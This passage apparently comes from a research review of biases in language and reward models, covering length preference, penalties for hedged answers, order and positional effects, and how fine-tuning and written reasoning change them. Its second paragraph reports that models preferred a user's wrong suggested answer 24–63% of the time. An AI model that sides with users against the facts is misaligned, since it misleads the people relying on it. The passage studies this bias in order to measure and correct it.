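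Removing one bias can create its opposite, as the results on length show. The developers of the recent models chose training data to stop them from favouring long replies. Fein and colleagues gave each model a right and a wrong solution to a mathematics problem, both about 180 words long, and then expanded the right one to nearly 480 words. AllenAI-Llama-8B preferred the right solution 81.2% of the time before the expansion and 56.2% after it. DeBERTa, which was trained without this precaution, went from 49.5% to 83.7%. Removing a direction for length raised AllenAI-Llama-8B's preference for the expanded right solution from 56.2% to 75.5%.

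Other biases persist. When a correct answer began with an expression of doubt, the models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 points, and the correction removed nearly all of this penalty. Agreement with the user was harder to fix. On questions the models could otherwise answer correctly, they preferred a wrong answer suggested by the user 24–63% of the time. Removing a direction for agreement often reduced this, but it also made the models less likely to accept correct suggestions when they needed them. The models' scores also correlated weakly with how closely a reply resembled the writing of particular language models. The researchers think this bias is too entangled with content for this kind of correction.

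### Why a newer model might be less sensitive

A newer model may depend less on order because its developer shuffled the training data, because it is larger, because it writes out its reasoning or because it knows more of the answers. Most comparisons between released models involve several of these differences at once. For example, the gpt-oss models differ from Qwen2.5 in size, training data and the amount of reasoning they do, so their steadiness is not evidence that perturbation works or that it was unnecessary.

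Language models can favour certain positions regardless of a question's content. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh, 2026) measured how much each position in a ten-word window contributed to predicting the next word in four older models. The pattern was almost the same for natural and scrambled text, with the most recent words counting for more in deeper layers. The architecture could cause this bias, but a model could also learn it from ordinary text, where recent words are often the most informative. Yu and colleagues could show how much the training data mattered in retrievers only because they controlled those data.

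The effect of written reasoning is easier to establish, because Li and colleagues tested the same weights with and without it. The change of prompt therefore caused the difference in the gap. It remains unclear whether reasoning makes a model compare the options more carefully or just leaves it with fewer questions to guess on.

G1 is a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5, so the two can also be compared fairly directly. Fine-tuning on graphs in a single format made accuracy more dependent on edge order and format. But G1's training combined worked solutions with reinforcement learning, and the comparison cannot separate their effects. It also does not show what would have happened if the training graphs had been shuffled and renamed.
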